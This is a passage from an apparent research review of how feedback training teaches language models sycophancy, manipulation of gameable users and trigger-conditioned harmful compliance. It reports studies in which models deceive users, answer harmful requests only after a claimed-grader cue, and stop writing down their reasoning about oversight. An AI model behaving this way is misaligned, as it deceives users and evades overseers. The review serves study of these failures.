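The threshold helps explain why the model didn't target users when their goals were hidden. According to Zhang and colleagues, the user's opening message identified the goal with a balanced accuracy of only 63%. When 24.6% of users seek validation, a cue that is equally accurate for both groups must be right more than 75% of the time to be worth acting on. The rest of each conversation may have added some information, but apparently not enough.

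The threshold doesn't explain why the model became more lenient with everyone. The other users probably penalised endorsement only mildly, so the validation-seekers, a quarter of the users, could make endorsement earn more reward on average than candour. If the others had disliked endorsement as much as the validation-seekers liked it, candour would have remained the best default.

Zhang and colleagues also tried marking each user's type with an arbitrary tag, much like the favourite colours. The model did not target users in this version, but it learned a different way to earn reward, and they ran the version only once. It is therefore unclear whether targeting in their setup requires a cue with an obvious meaning.

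### Safety data and a judge that filters the training examples

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harmful behaviour. In one, they mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect on therapy talk, even when those examples made up 75% of the data, probably because they looked nothing like the therapy conversations and so the policy could learn to answer the safety examples well without changing how it treated the app's users.

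In the other, a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The experimenters tried giving the judge a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the policy from lying that a booking had succeeded, but the policy learned instead to steer users away from booking, for instance by suggesting other dates or destinations. The judge often missed this, although the failed tool call was in its input and its instructions explained that hiding an error was deceptive. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the policy still became harmful because it learned from the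 borderline ones that remained.

Filtering changes which responses can earn a reward. If the judge misses a subtle version of the harmful response, that version still pays.

### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues ran their trained policies on two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The sycophancy tests check whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. The toxicity test asks the model to complete sentences. Even policies trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. Policies trained on therapy conversations with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original.

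These tests contain no notes about a dependent user who wants permission to gamble, so they are like a test of rater B's influence in which B's name never appears. Realistic conversations would be better, but averaging over them could still hide the problem. If a policy harmed every gameable user and nobody else, a tester who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two harmful ones.

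Continued safety training made the harm even harder to detect, because it improved the policies' scores on these tests but did little to change their behaviour in therapy talk. A judge model could recognise the harm in therapy talk and political questions, but only when it read conversations like those used in training, which outside testers may not have.

Standard tests can also miss a general shift. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original on a standard sycophancy test, but their endorsement of posters who were at fault rose by 6 to 25 points.

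### Why paid annotators are harder to target

A policy usually gets no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it is trained on a mixed schedule, in which the reinforcement rule changes without a signal. Williams and colleagues conclude that the policy can't target the weaknesses of individual annotators and can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

They make an exception for annotators who talk to the model before judging it, as some do when helping build training data. What these annotators write can reveal something about them. The experiment with identical openings shows how much a short conversation can reveal, although its two types of user differed more sharply than most annotators would.

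### Simulated users and real ones

The most serious objection to these experiments is that all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues wrote the disagreement into the instructions for the rating model, so their results don't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging an addiction. They also acknowledge that parts of the setup were unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always failed. They argue that an experiment with real users would have been expensive and potentially unethical, and that at least a small minority of real users would plausibly give feedback like this. Given the 2% result, that is a reasonable reply about the size of the group. It is less convincing about the cue, because the simulated users came with a description saying they were easily led, and few real users do.

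Real feedback is also much sparser. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot at Meta partly on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions users could leave on its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. If 2% of users were gameable and reacted as often as everyone else, about one message in 50,000 would carry a reaction from a gameable user. A large company could still collect many such reactions, but other users' reactions would far outnumber them.

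The training increased Love reactions from real users by up to 28% in a live comparison. The chatbot also became more cheerful and began to say goodbye when there was no reason to. Replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the farewell had become associated with reward. This is evidence that feedback from real users can teach a chatbot unwanted habits, but Han and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot treated some users differently from others.

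Another team at Meta decided against training directly on predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model that predicts thumbs-up learns to favour flattery. They used that model's predictions only to help choose training examples.

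### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known case with real users, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and soon found that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

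The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. User ratings were therefore probably part of the cause, but OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't published an experiment that separates their effects.

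Before the release, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.

Both accounts describe a general shift in the model's personality, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with hidden goals. Neither provides evidence that GPT-4o had learned which users would reward flattery. OpenAI mentions that the model's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly. Even a broad increase wouldn't show targeting, because a model can flatter the people it remembers without having learned who rewards flattery. To look for targeting, OpenAI could have sent the same message with different user histories and checked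 whether the model flattered most where the history suggested that the user would reward it. Overall approval ratings wouldn't reveal targeting, because a model that flattered only the users who liked flattery would get more thumbs-up from them and no extra complaints from anyone else.

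## A model rewarded for misbehaviour only when the user claims to be its grader

In a supplementary experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) rewarded a language model for answering harmful requests only when the user began by claiming to be one of the model's graders, the evaluators that score its answers. This cue was much more explicit than the hints from which chatbots learned which simulated users to manipulate.

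The model was gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The experimenters trained it with GRPO, the method Eshuijs and colleagues used with simulated users.

### One request, two opposite rewards

Each training step used 32 requests, 16 of them harmful, 8 borderline and 8 ordinary. The model saw each request twice, once preceded by the claim and once without it, and wrote 16 answers each time. In the claim, the user gave a name, described a role as a grader, said which kinds of answers scored badly and asked for secrecy.

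Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how fully it did what the request asked, regardless of whether the request should have been answered. The experimenters reversed the score's sign when a harmful request came without the user's claim to be the grader. A complete answer to a harmful request therefore earned 1 with the claim and −1 without it, while a refusal earned close to 0 either way. Helpful answers to other requests earned reward with or without the claim.

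A model would average a reward of about 0 on the harmful requests whether it always answered or always refused. It would average a little under 0.5 if it answered only when the user claimed to be its grader. The claim was therefore nearly as useful to the model as a rater's name is when two raters with opposite tastes each rate half the responses.

No human grader took part. The same judge model scored every answer, and only the sign of the reward depended on whether the user claimed to be the grader. The claim was false, but it perfectly predicted which answers would earn reward. The experiment can therefore show that a model learns to respond to a claim about an evaluator, but not that it would learn to recognise a real evaluator.

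### Generalization, then discrimination

Every ten steps, the experimenters tested the model on 313 harmful requests that were not in its training data, with and without the claim. Before training, it gave no harmful answers in either condition. Because the claim stated what the grader wanted, a model inclined to please graders could have complied even then, but this model complied only after reinforcement.

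After 150 steps, the model answered 96% of the requests (about 300) harmfully when the user claimed to be its grader, and under 1% (at most 3) when the user didn't. The requests were the same both times, so the claim must have caused the difference. As with the simulated users, a safety test without the claim would have found almost nothing wrong.

Midway through training, the model also gave harmful answers to as many as a third of the requests in which the user did not claim to be its grader. These answers then became less common. *SSCC TD* describes a similar sequence in one of Pavlov's experiments, in which a dog got food after a luminous circle but not after a luminous square. The dog first salivated at both shapes and later only at the circle. Psychologists call the early spread generalization and the later separation discrimination.

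*Assigning Function to Adult-Born Neurons* credits Rescorla and colleagues with finding that generalization between two stimuli depends on how much strength their shared elements have gained. Here the shared element is the harmful request. Suppose that the request and the user's claim to be the grader are equally salient, and that rewarded pairs of the two alternate with unrewarded requests alone. Under the Rescorla–Wagner equation, with λ at 1 for reward and 0 for no reward, and with small learning rates, the request's own strength rises to about 0.27 and then falls back to zero, while the claim's strength climbs towards 1. These strengths aren't percentages of requests, so only the rise and fall can be compared with the model's results.

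The training method probably helped produce the same pattern. Pavlov's dog could learn every time it saw the square that no food followed, but the model could learn about the penalty only by giving harmful answers to requests without the claim. This is because GRPO compares the scores of answers to the same prompt, and 16 refusals score nearly the same. Rewarding harmful answers after the claim could therefore make them more likely on plain requests too, with no penalty to counteract this at first. Once the model began giving harmful answers to plain requests, the penalty could start to discourage them.

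### A person, a role, a preference or a form of words

The claim combined several elements, any of which could have gained control. At the end of training, the experimenters tested five altered versions.

| Version | Named person | Role as grader | Preference for full answers | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | None | Kept | Kept | Different |
| New name | Changed | Kept | Kept | Almost identical |
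| Off duty | Kept | Kept, but this conversation isn't scored | Kept | Identical, with an addition |
| Two denials, one longer than the other | Denied | Denied | Denied | Largely shared |

The harmful answers spread to similar claims, including the paraphrase, and spread less to the denials.

The model's misbehaviour evidently didn't depend on the grader's name, because the paraphrase contains no name. Learning the name would also have helped little, because training never included a second grader with a different name and the opposite preference, so the name added no information to the rest of the claim. The children who played for one adult and not another, by contrast, had two people to tell apart.

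Wording alone doesn't explain the results either. The denials repeat much more of the original claim than the paraphrase does, so a model that only matched words should have responded more to the denials, and this one didn't. But it did answer harmfully more often after a denial than after no claim, which a model that responded only to meaning shouldn't have done. The model seems to have responded partly to what the claim meant and partly to its words or subject.

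Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found a similar mixture after training GPT-4.1 to imitate examples. Some examples answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, and every training prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. After training, the model adopted the Hitler persona almost every time a prompt combined that instruction with the answer format used in training. It also adopted the persona at a substantial rate when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

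In both experiments, nothing in training had taught the model to treat a denial differently from a claim. Khursheed and colleagues trained their model on prompts with the full claim or no claim, but none with a statement that merely resembled the claim. *Role of Cue Training, Context, and Stimulus Intensity on Fear Generalization* reports that people generalised fear less after training with both a danger signal and a safe one than after training with the danger signal alone. By analogy, penalising harmful answers after denials should help limit the model's misbehaviour to prompts in which the user claims to be its grader.

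Rewarding misbehaviour only when the user claims to be the grader might not completely restrict it to that claim. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained a model to behave differently when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, and included as many near misses as true cases. By one measure, the model's internal activity was still 6.1 standard deviations from the norm for harmless prompts when the prompt involved Harry Potter without the obsession, and 5.0 when it involved obsession with other fiction. However, such internal differences don't necessarily change what a model does.

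Separating the grader's role from the grader's preference is harder, because the trained claim and the similar claims all included both. The most informative addition would be a grader who prefers cautious answers. If the model still answered harmfully, the role would be determining its behaviour, and if it refused, the preference would matter. An ordinary user who asks for full answers would test the preference without the role. The off-duty version instead tests whether the model's behaviour depends on the grader scoring this conversation. Khursheed and colleagues draw no separate conclusion from it.

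Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) varied a grader's preference while keeping its role the same in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who want honesty, and the other swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

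A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, taken before any safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded completion and 9% of the time when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. A model that followed the company's leaders would have broken the promise more often when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty. The experimenters put the grader's preference into training documents partly because a capable model may treat a preference stated in its prompt as a test.

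A simpler experiment with o3's training checkpoints also suggests that meaning matters more than form. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the prompt contained a hint that one output would earn a higher value than the one the user had asked for. The late checkpoint followed the hint when the prompt called that value a reward, a score or a grade, but not when it called it a cost or a loss. If the model had followed any conspicuous hint, the label should have made no difference.

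### Reasoning that cites the grader

By the end of training, the reasoning before 94% of the model's harmful answers treated the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply. The reasoning before 22% raised the possibility that the conversation was a test or that the user's claim was a trick. At least 16% of the harmful answers followed reasoning that did both, so the model quite often considered that the grader might not be real and still gave the grader's wishes as its reason.

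A judge model assigned these labels after reading only the reasoning before harmful answers, so they don't show how often suspicion of a test led to a refusal. There can't have been many refusals, though, because 96% of requests got harmful answers.

The 94% suggests, but doesn't prove, that the preference drove the model's behaviour. The reward never depended on the reasoning, so the experimenters didn't directly train the model to mention graders. But the user's claim already gives the preference as a reason, and a model could repeat that reason without relying on it. Højmark and colleagues add that a model can also act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

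Models can also start to reason about evaluation without being trained on such a claim. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) examined a stage of o3's reinforcement learning that included no alignment tasks. During this stage, the share of samples on alignment tests in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Reasoning about oversight also rose on a task where the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase.

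Such reasoning can become less visible after further training. In one test, where the model could falsify logs to avoid a penalty, reasoning about feedback or oversight fell from 54.9% of samples at the end of that training to 2.7% in the released o3, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model had come to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. A monitor that searched for mentions of graders would have caught nearly all the harmful answers in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, but it may not work as well on a model with more training.

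### When the signal is a style of request

In the main experiment, Khursheed and colleagues used mathematical phrasing as the signal, with no mention of an evaluator. They rewrote harmful requests as problems with variables, constraints and something to maximise. They otherwise kept the contingency the same, rewarding the model for answering the rewritten request and penalising it for answering the plain one. The rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps and reached 92% after 120.

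This behaviour also spread to signals similar to the one used in training. Harmful answers became somewhat more common when the experimenters rewrote requests as programming tasks, but barely increased when they rewrote them as dramatic scenes, began them with "Hypothetically" or left them plain.

When requests were written in mathematical notation, the model had no grader to cite and justified itself differently. After 120 steps, it argued in its reasoning that its rules didn't apply before 34% of its harmful answers. It often gave no justification at all, apparently treating the request as an ordinary optimisation problem. Models that had first learned a written set of rules, including one against causing harm, argued their way around the rules before 92% of their harmful answers. The earlier training slowed the rise in harmful answers, which reached 60% after 60 steps, but these models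 had nearly caught up by step 120.

Reinforcement can therefore attach the same misbehaviour to a claim about the evaluator or to a style of writing. Each cue reliably separated rewarded harmful answers from penalised ones.

The two experiments don't show which kind of cue a model learns faster. Before training, gpt-oss-20b already gave harmful answers to 8% of requests in the mathematical style, which GRPO could reinforce from the first step, but it gave none to requests with the claim. Khursheed and colleagues describe the claim as an arbitrary trigger, but a paragraph about scores and graders may be easier to connect with reward than one about the weather, or it may make a model more suspicious. They didn't train a comparison model on an irrelevant opening. With simulated users, a favourite colour worked faster than a note calling the user gullible, so a meaningful cue doesn't always have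 the advantage.

### One run, with a claim that was always reliable

Khursheed and colleagues did only one training run with the grader claim. The gap between 96% and under 1% is too large to be sampling error, but another run might generalise differently to the altered claims. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 identically and found that an instruction to be funny when role-playing brought out the Hitler persona between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the copy. The midway spread to plain requests could vary just as much between runs.

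In the experiment, the claim was explicit and always accurate about the reward, but outside it anyone can type a false one. Suppose that a share g of the users who claim to be graders reward harmful answers, that a harmful answer earns 1 from them and −1 from the others, and that a refusal earns 0. Giving a harmful answer after the claim then earns g − (1 − g) on average, which is positive only if more than half the claims are genuine. In the experiment, g was effectively 1. A label that the developer attaches to the evaluator would be harder to forge than a typed claim.

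Khursheed and colleagues deliberately rewarded misbehaviour only when the user claimed to be the grader, and they added that claim to the start of half of all training prompts. They call the design very contrived, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce so clean a rule by accident. They compare their main experiment to a human grader who sabotages a model so that it helps with misuse only after a secret signal. Such a saboteur would need control over the reward, which they consider a somewhat unrealistic threat.

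## Telling the model how reliable its evaluator is

Developers can also deliberately give a model cues about its evaluator to limit the damage from flawed feedback. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach a short description of the evaluator to each training example. At deployment, they name a stricter evaluator than any used in training. When evaluators with different flaws alternate without labels, training is a mixed schedule, and adding labels makes it a multiple schedule. The model must also generalise at deployment to a signal it has never seen.

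Telling the model how reliable its evaluator is helps most when a developer knows how its evaluators tend to go wrong but not which of their judgements are wrong. For example, a company may know that some raters accept whatever a confident user tells them. If it knew which ratings were mistaken, it could correct them. Harris and colleagues accept that labels describing the feedback will be imperfect too, but think it is easier to describe feedback accurately than to give feedback that accurately reflects what we want.

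### Political answers with an editorial label

The first experiment used no reward. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned by imitating 6,300 answers to political requests, so the contradictions were between examples. Another language model had written each answer from one of four editorial perspectives, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Answers written from a progressive perspective were strong for progressive requests and weak for conservative ones, and the pattern was reversed for conservative perspectives.

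Harris and colleagues trained one version of the model with each prompt labelled with the correct perspective, one with no labels and one with shuffled labels. They then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs of requests from opposing political sides. The deployment label, which never appeared in training, described an unbiased evaluator that gives all perspectives equal rigour. A judge model decided whether the two answers in each pair were equally good.

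| Model | Even-handed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Before this training | 82.0% | 8.7% |

The shuffled labels added the same kind of text to the prompts but carried no information about the answers. They didn't help, so extra text alone can't explain the improvement.

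The original model did best of all when given the same unbiased label, so a developer who wanted only even-handed answers would have done better not to train it further. Training on slanted answers without labels lowered its score by 32 percentage points, and correct labels prevented 15 points of that loss, a little under half. Training on labeled slanted data could still be worthwhile if the data also taught something valuable, such as knowledge of a subject, but the only such benefit the experiment measured was a drop in refusals.

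The 82.0% also suggests a simpler explanation for the result, one that doesn't require the model to have learned anything about evaluators. The original model could already follow the unbiased label as an ordinary instruction. Correct labels in training may have preserved this behaviour, while shuffled labels may have trained the model to ignore such instructions. Harris and colleagues also caution that the judge is from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers, and might favour that model's style.

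### Checking sums for a suggestible evaluator

In the second experiment, which used reinforcement, a user answered a one-digit addition problem and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether the answer was correct. Half of the users' answers were right. The reward depended on a suggestibility score, s, which measured how much the evaluator rewarded agreement with a wrong answer.

| User's answer | Model's reply | Reward | Lenient evaluator, s = 1.5 | Strict evaluator, s = 0.5 |
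|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Incorrect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Correct | s | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | Correct | The larger of 1 and s | 1.5 | 1 |
| Right | Incorrect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the lenient evaluator, a model that always agrees averages 1.5 and one that checks the sums averages 1.25. With the strict evaluator, always agreeing averages 0.75 and checking averages 1. So the two evaluators reward opposite replies to the same wrong sum, and the best reply changes when s passes 1.

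During training, s varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label expressed it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. At deployment the label was 0%, which indicates an evaluator that gives no reward for agreeing with a wrong answer.

A model without labels gains nothing on average by checking the sums. Because s averages 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earns 1 on average, the same as correcting it. Both strategies average about 1.06 across all episodes. A model that reads the label and corrects wrong answers only when s is below 1 averages about 1.13. Reading the label adds only about 0.06 per episode, before the experimenters' adjustments to the reward.

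| Model | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Before this training | 47.4% | 52.6% |

The false-agreement figures seem to be shares of all prompts, since the original model's false agreement and accuracy add up to 100%. If so, the original model agreed with about 95% of the wrong answers, and training with correct labels reduced this to about 43%. In the political experiment, training with correct labels didn't improve on the original model.

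That average combines two very different outcomes. Of the nine runs with correct labels, the model learned to use the label in six and stayed sycophantic in three. The reported mean and spread would fit about 11% false agreement in the six runs and about 43% in the three. All nine runs had the same contingencies and an accurate label in every prompt, and differed only in random seed, so a model can evidently fail to learn a useful cue even when it is available.

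The original model's tendency to agree probably explains much of this, because it meant the model rarely produced the reply that strict evaluators prefer. The experimenters' bonus for varied replies should have helped, but it wasn't enough in every run. The label's small value can't have helped either.

The experimenters also tested each model every 50 steps with a label of 17% and used the results to choose which version to keep. That label did not appear in training, but it described a strict evaluator much like the one at deployment. A developer with unreliable feedback may have no trustworthy way to run such a test.

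### Asking for the flaw during training

Inoculation prompting also changes the prompt during training to limit what a model learns from flawed data. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) and Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) introduced it separately, in papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, trains on the flawed data as usual and then removes the instruction.

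Wichers and colleagues trained models on code that cheats by passing one visible test and failing on everything else. They instructed the models in each training prompt to write that kind of code. When later given ordinary prompts, these models cheated less and wrote more correct solutions than models trained without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, but still often in capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

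This resembles the blocking that Kamin found in rats. An instruction that already predicts Spanish leaves little for the rest of the prompt to predict. The analogy also fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that an instruction usually protects better if it strongly elicits the behaviour before training.

A name can serve as the instruction if the model has learned what it stands for. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model to answer in capitals when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals. Calling it Bob during this training limited the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, but calling it Alice was less effective at limiting the spread of capitals. Both names referred to the assistant, but a rater's name could presumably gain meaning in the same way.

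Both methods use the prompt to account for a flaw in the training data, then change the prompt at deployment. Inoculation needs only one instruction and works even if every example has the same flaw. Evaluation-Conditioned Training needs evaluators that differ, because the model has to learn how the rewarded answer changes with the label. With inoculation, the flaw is supposed to disappear when the instruction is removed, whereas the labels are meant to teach a pattern that extends to a better evaluator. Harris and colleagues didn't compare the two methods directly.

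### Later tests of inoculation

Some later results strongly favour inoculation. *Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, and that relevant instructions worked better than placebo prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which tested inoculation in reinforcement learning, two models exploited a loophole almost every time while the prompt described it, but almost never after the experimenters removed the description.

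Part of the benefit may have little to do with the instruction's meaning. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that repeating irrelevant prompts throughout training sometimes suppressed a behaviour when the prompts were later absent. The model had tied what it learned to whatever stayed constant in its prompts. This didn't happen in every setup, and the researchers couldn't determine how much of inoculation's effect it explains.

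The same effect could have helped in the political experiment, where an unfamiliar label might switch off the slant learned in training and bring back the original model's more even-handed answers. The shuffled-label comparison doesn't fully rule this out, because a model trained on shuffled labels has learned to ignore them, familiar or not. An unfamiliar label with no political meaning would be a better test. This explanation doesn't work for the sums, because the original model was as sycophantic there as the models trained without useful labels.

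Inoculation has had mixed results against sycophancy. Wichers and colleagues reduced it in a small model that checked users' solutions to maths problems, but telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" as if it was.

*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used a version of that task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts. Instructions placed after the user's message reduced agreement with false answers by 20.9 percentage points on average, but the models genuinely corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses. They refused the task, gave no usable answer or kept the user's mistake while appearing to disagree. We can't tell from Harris and colleagues' second experiment whether evaluator labels avoid this problem, because the model only had to reply "correct" or "incorrect", not supply the right sum.

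### When the evaluator seems lenient

The main worry about evaluator labels is that a model trained to be careful for strict evaluators also learns to be careless for lenient ones. The reward for checking sums encouraged this, since agreeing with a wrong answer earned up to 1.5 and correcting it earned 1. When Harris and colleagues varied the label at test time, the models trained with correct labels agreed with more wrong answers when the label indicated a more lenient evaluator. The label was part of the ordinary prompt, so a user could type a lenient one, much as users could falsely claim to be graders.

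A model might also infer, without being told, that its evaluator is lenient. Chatbots trained on simulated users picked up on hints about who would reward bad advice, and a model could weigh similar hints against a label of 0%. Harris and colleagues consider the related objection that a model may discount a description of its evaluator that it finds implausible. They expect the description to have some influence anyway, since the model is otherwise uncertain about its evaluator, but they say the problem deserves more attention. Their experiments varied only the explicit labels. A more direct test would keep the label at 0% and change how easily persuaded the user sounds.

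Inoculated models give some reason for concern because unwanted behaviour often returns under prompts that don't ask for it. In Dubiński and colleagues' Hitler experiment, the instruction about unexpected characters was an inoculation prompt. They also trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model later gave misaligned answers when the prompt merely called it "a maximally truth-seeking AI", although the original model didn't.

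The training method makes a difference. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. Training on its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning. After that training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time with the inoculation prompt present, compared with 21.6% after training on the other model's answers. It also gave no misaligned answers under two similarly worded prompts, one harmless and one opposite in meaning. But in a version of this comparison with other models, one of them showed no such improvement.

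Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for what the triggering prompts have in common. Their inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the one used in training. Other prompts brought the behaviour back more strongly when they produced an internal state similar to that produced by the training prompts. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similar wording did (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.67). By analogy, a conversation with an easily pleased user might affect a model much as a lenient label does, even if the two share no words.

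Models may become sensitive to lenient evaluators even without labels, though. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that Claude Fable 5 represents easier-to-exploit environments differently from harder ones, and that this distinction grew during training. If capable models learn the distinction anyway, leaving out the labels offers little protection.

The risk of using labels also depends on how the model would behave without them. In the sums experiment, models without useful labels agreed with wrong answers at high rates regardless of the label, so there was little good behaviour to lose. In the political experiment, a fairly even-handed model learned to slant its answers for partisan evaluators. Labels therefore look more attractive when the developer has to train on flawed feedback anyway than when it could leave a well-behaved model alone.

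Better training examples could reduce the risk. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) kept examples without the unwanted behaviour as 5% of the data and repeated them until they made up a quarter of training. They paired these examples with varied prompts that didn't ask for the behaviour, and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest. This reduced the unwanted behaviour under other prompts in all six setups, compared with plain inoculation. Unlike plain inoculation, the method shows the model both when the behaviour belongs and when it doesn't.

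The equivalent for evaluator labels would be examples in which the label indicates a strict evaluator, the user sounds easily persuaded and the reward follows the label. The label would then predict the reward better than the user's tone, so the model should come to rely on the label. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tied unwanted behaviour to a password, which a developer could strip from unauthorised users' messages. A similar password in the evaluator label would make it harder for users to forge a label indicating a lenient evaluator.

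## Reward models with the rater hidden and with the rater inferred

A policy's potential gain from identifying a rater depends on what its reward model has learned about raters. A reward model that never receives the raters' identities has to merge their contradictory choices into one score per answer. If a reward model can infer the rater, it can keep the raters' preferences separate, but its scores then change with the rater, which may reward the policy for tracking raters too.

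### What a pooled reward model learns

The formula that standard reward models use to predict raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. With u for an answer's score, the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)).

The gap d from the two-rater example is u(a) − u(b). Adding the same number to every score does not change the predicted choices, so choices determine only the gaps between scores.

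With two answers, the model can match any split among the raters. With three or more it often can't, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved what happens then. If the data are unlimited and every pair of answers comes up equally often, the fitted scores rank the answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory:

BC(a) = the average, over all answers b, of p(a, b).

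Here p(a, b) is the share of comparisons with b that a actually wins, and a counts as winning half the time against itself. Training stops moving an answer's score when its predicted wins equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so the answer with more wins ends up with the higher score.

Suppose 60% of raters share A's tastes, 40% share B's, and all of them compare three answers about the flawed essay. The candid answer states the flaw bluntly, the tactful one hints at it, and the flattering one leaves it out. Each rater always picks the answer with the higher utility, meaning its worth to that rater.

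| Answer | Utility to A's group | Utility to B's group | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| Tactful | 2 | 5 | 3.2 | 0.63 |
| Flattering | 0 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.30 |

The candid answer has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. The reward model still ranks the tactful answer first, because everyone prefers it to the flattering one, while the candid answer wins only 60% of its comparisons. The fitted scores imply that raters choose the tactful answer over the candid one 58% of the time, although only 40% do. Without the flattering answer, the model would have ranked the candid one first.

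Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can benefit from lying under Borda count. If A's group claimed to prefer the flattering answer to the tactful one, the tactful answer would lose enough comparisons for the candid answer to rank first.

Their example has only two options. A chatbot for college applicants asks users whether they want to hear about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from reading about the grants, while the rest gain 10. Mentioning the grants adds 1.2 units of utility on average, but users prefer it in only 20% of comparisons, so the trained chatbot stops doing it.

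In general, no algorithm can recover average utility from choices like these. If the candid answer were worth 3 to A's group instead of 10, every choice would stay the same, but the tactful answer would have the highest average. The pooled ranking does match the ranking by average utility when hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to each answer's utility, as momentary carelessness might, but groups with opposed tastes don't produce that kind of noise.

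Borda count gives little extra weight to intense preferences, which hurts the students who need the grants. Ranking by average utility would give those preferences more weight, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

### Scores with a spread

Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that a beats b is

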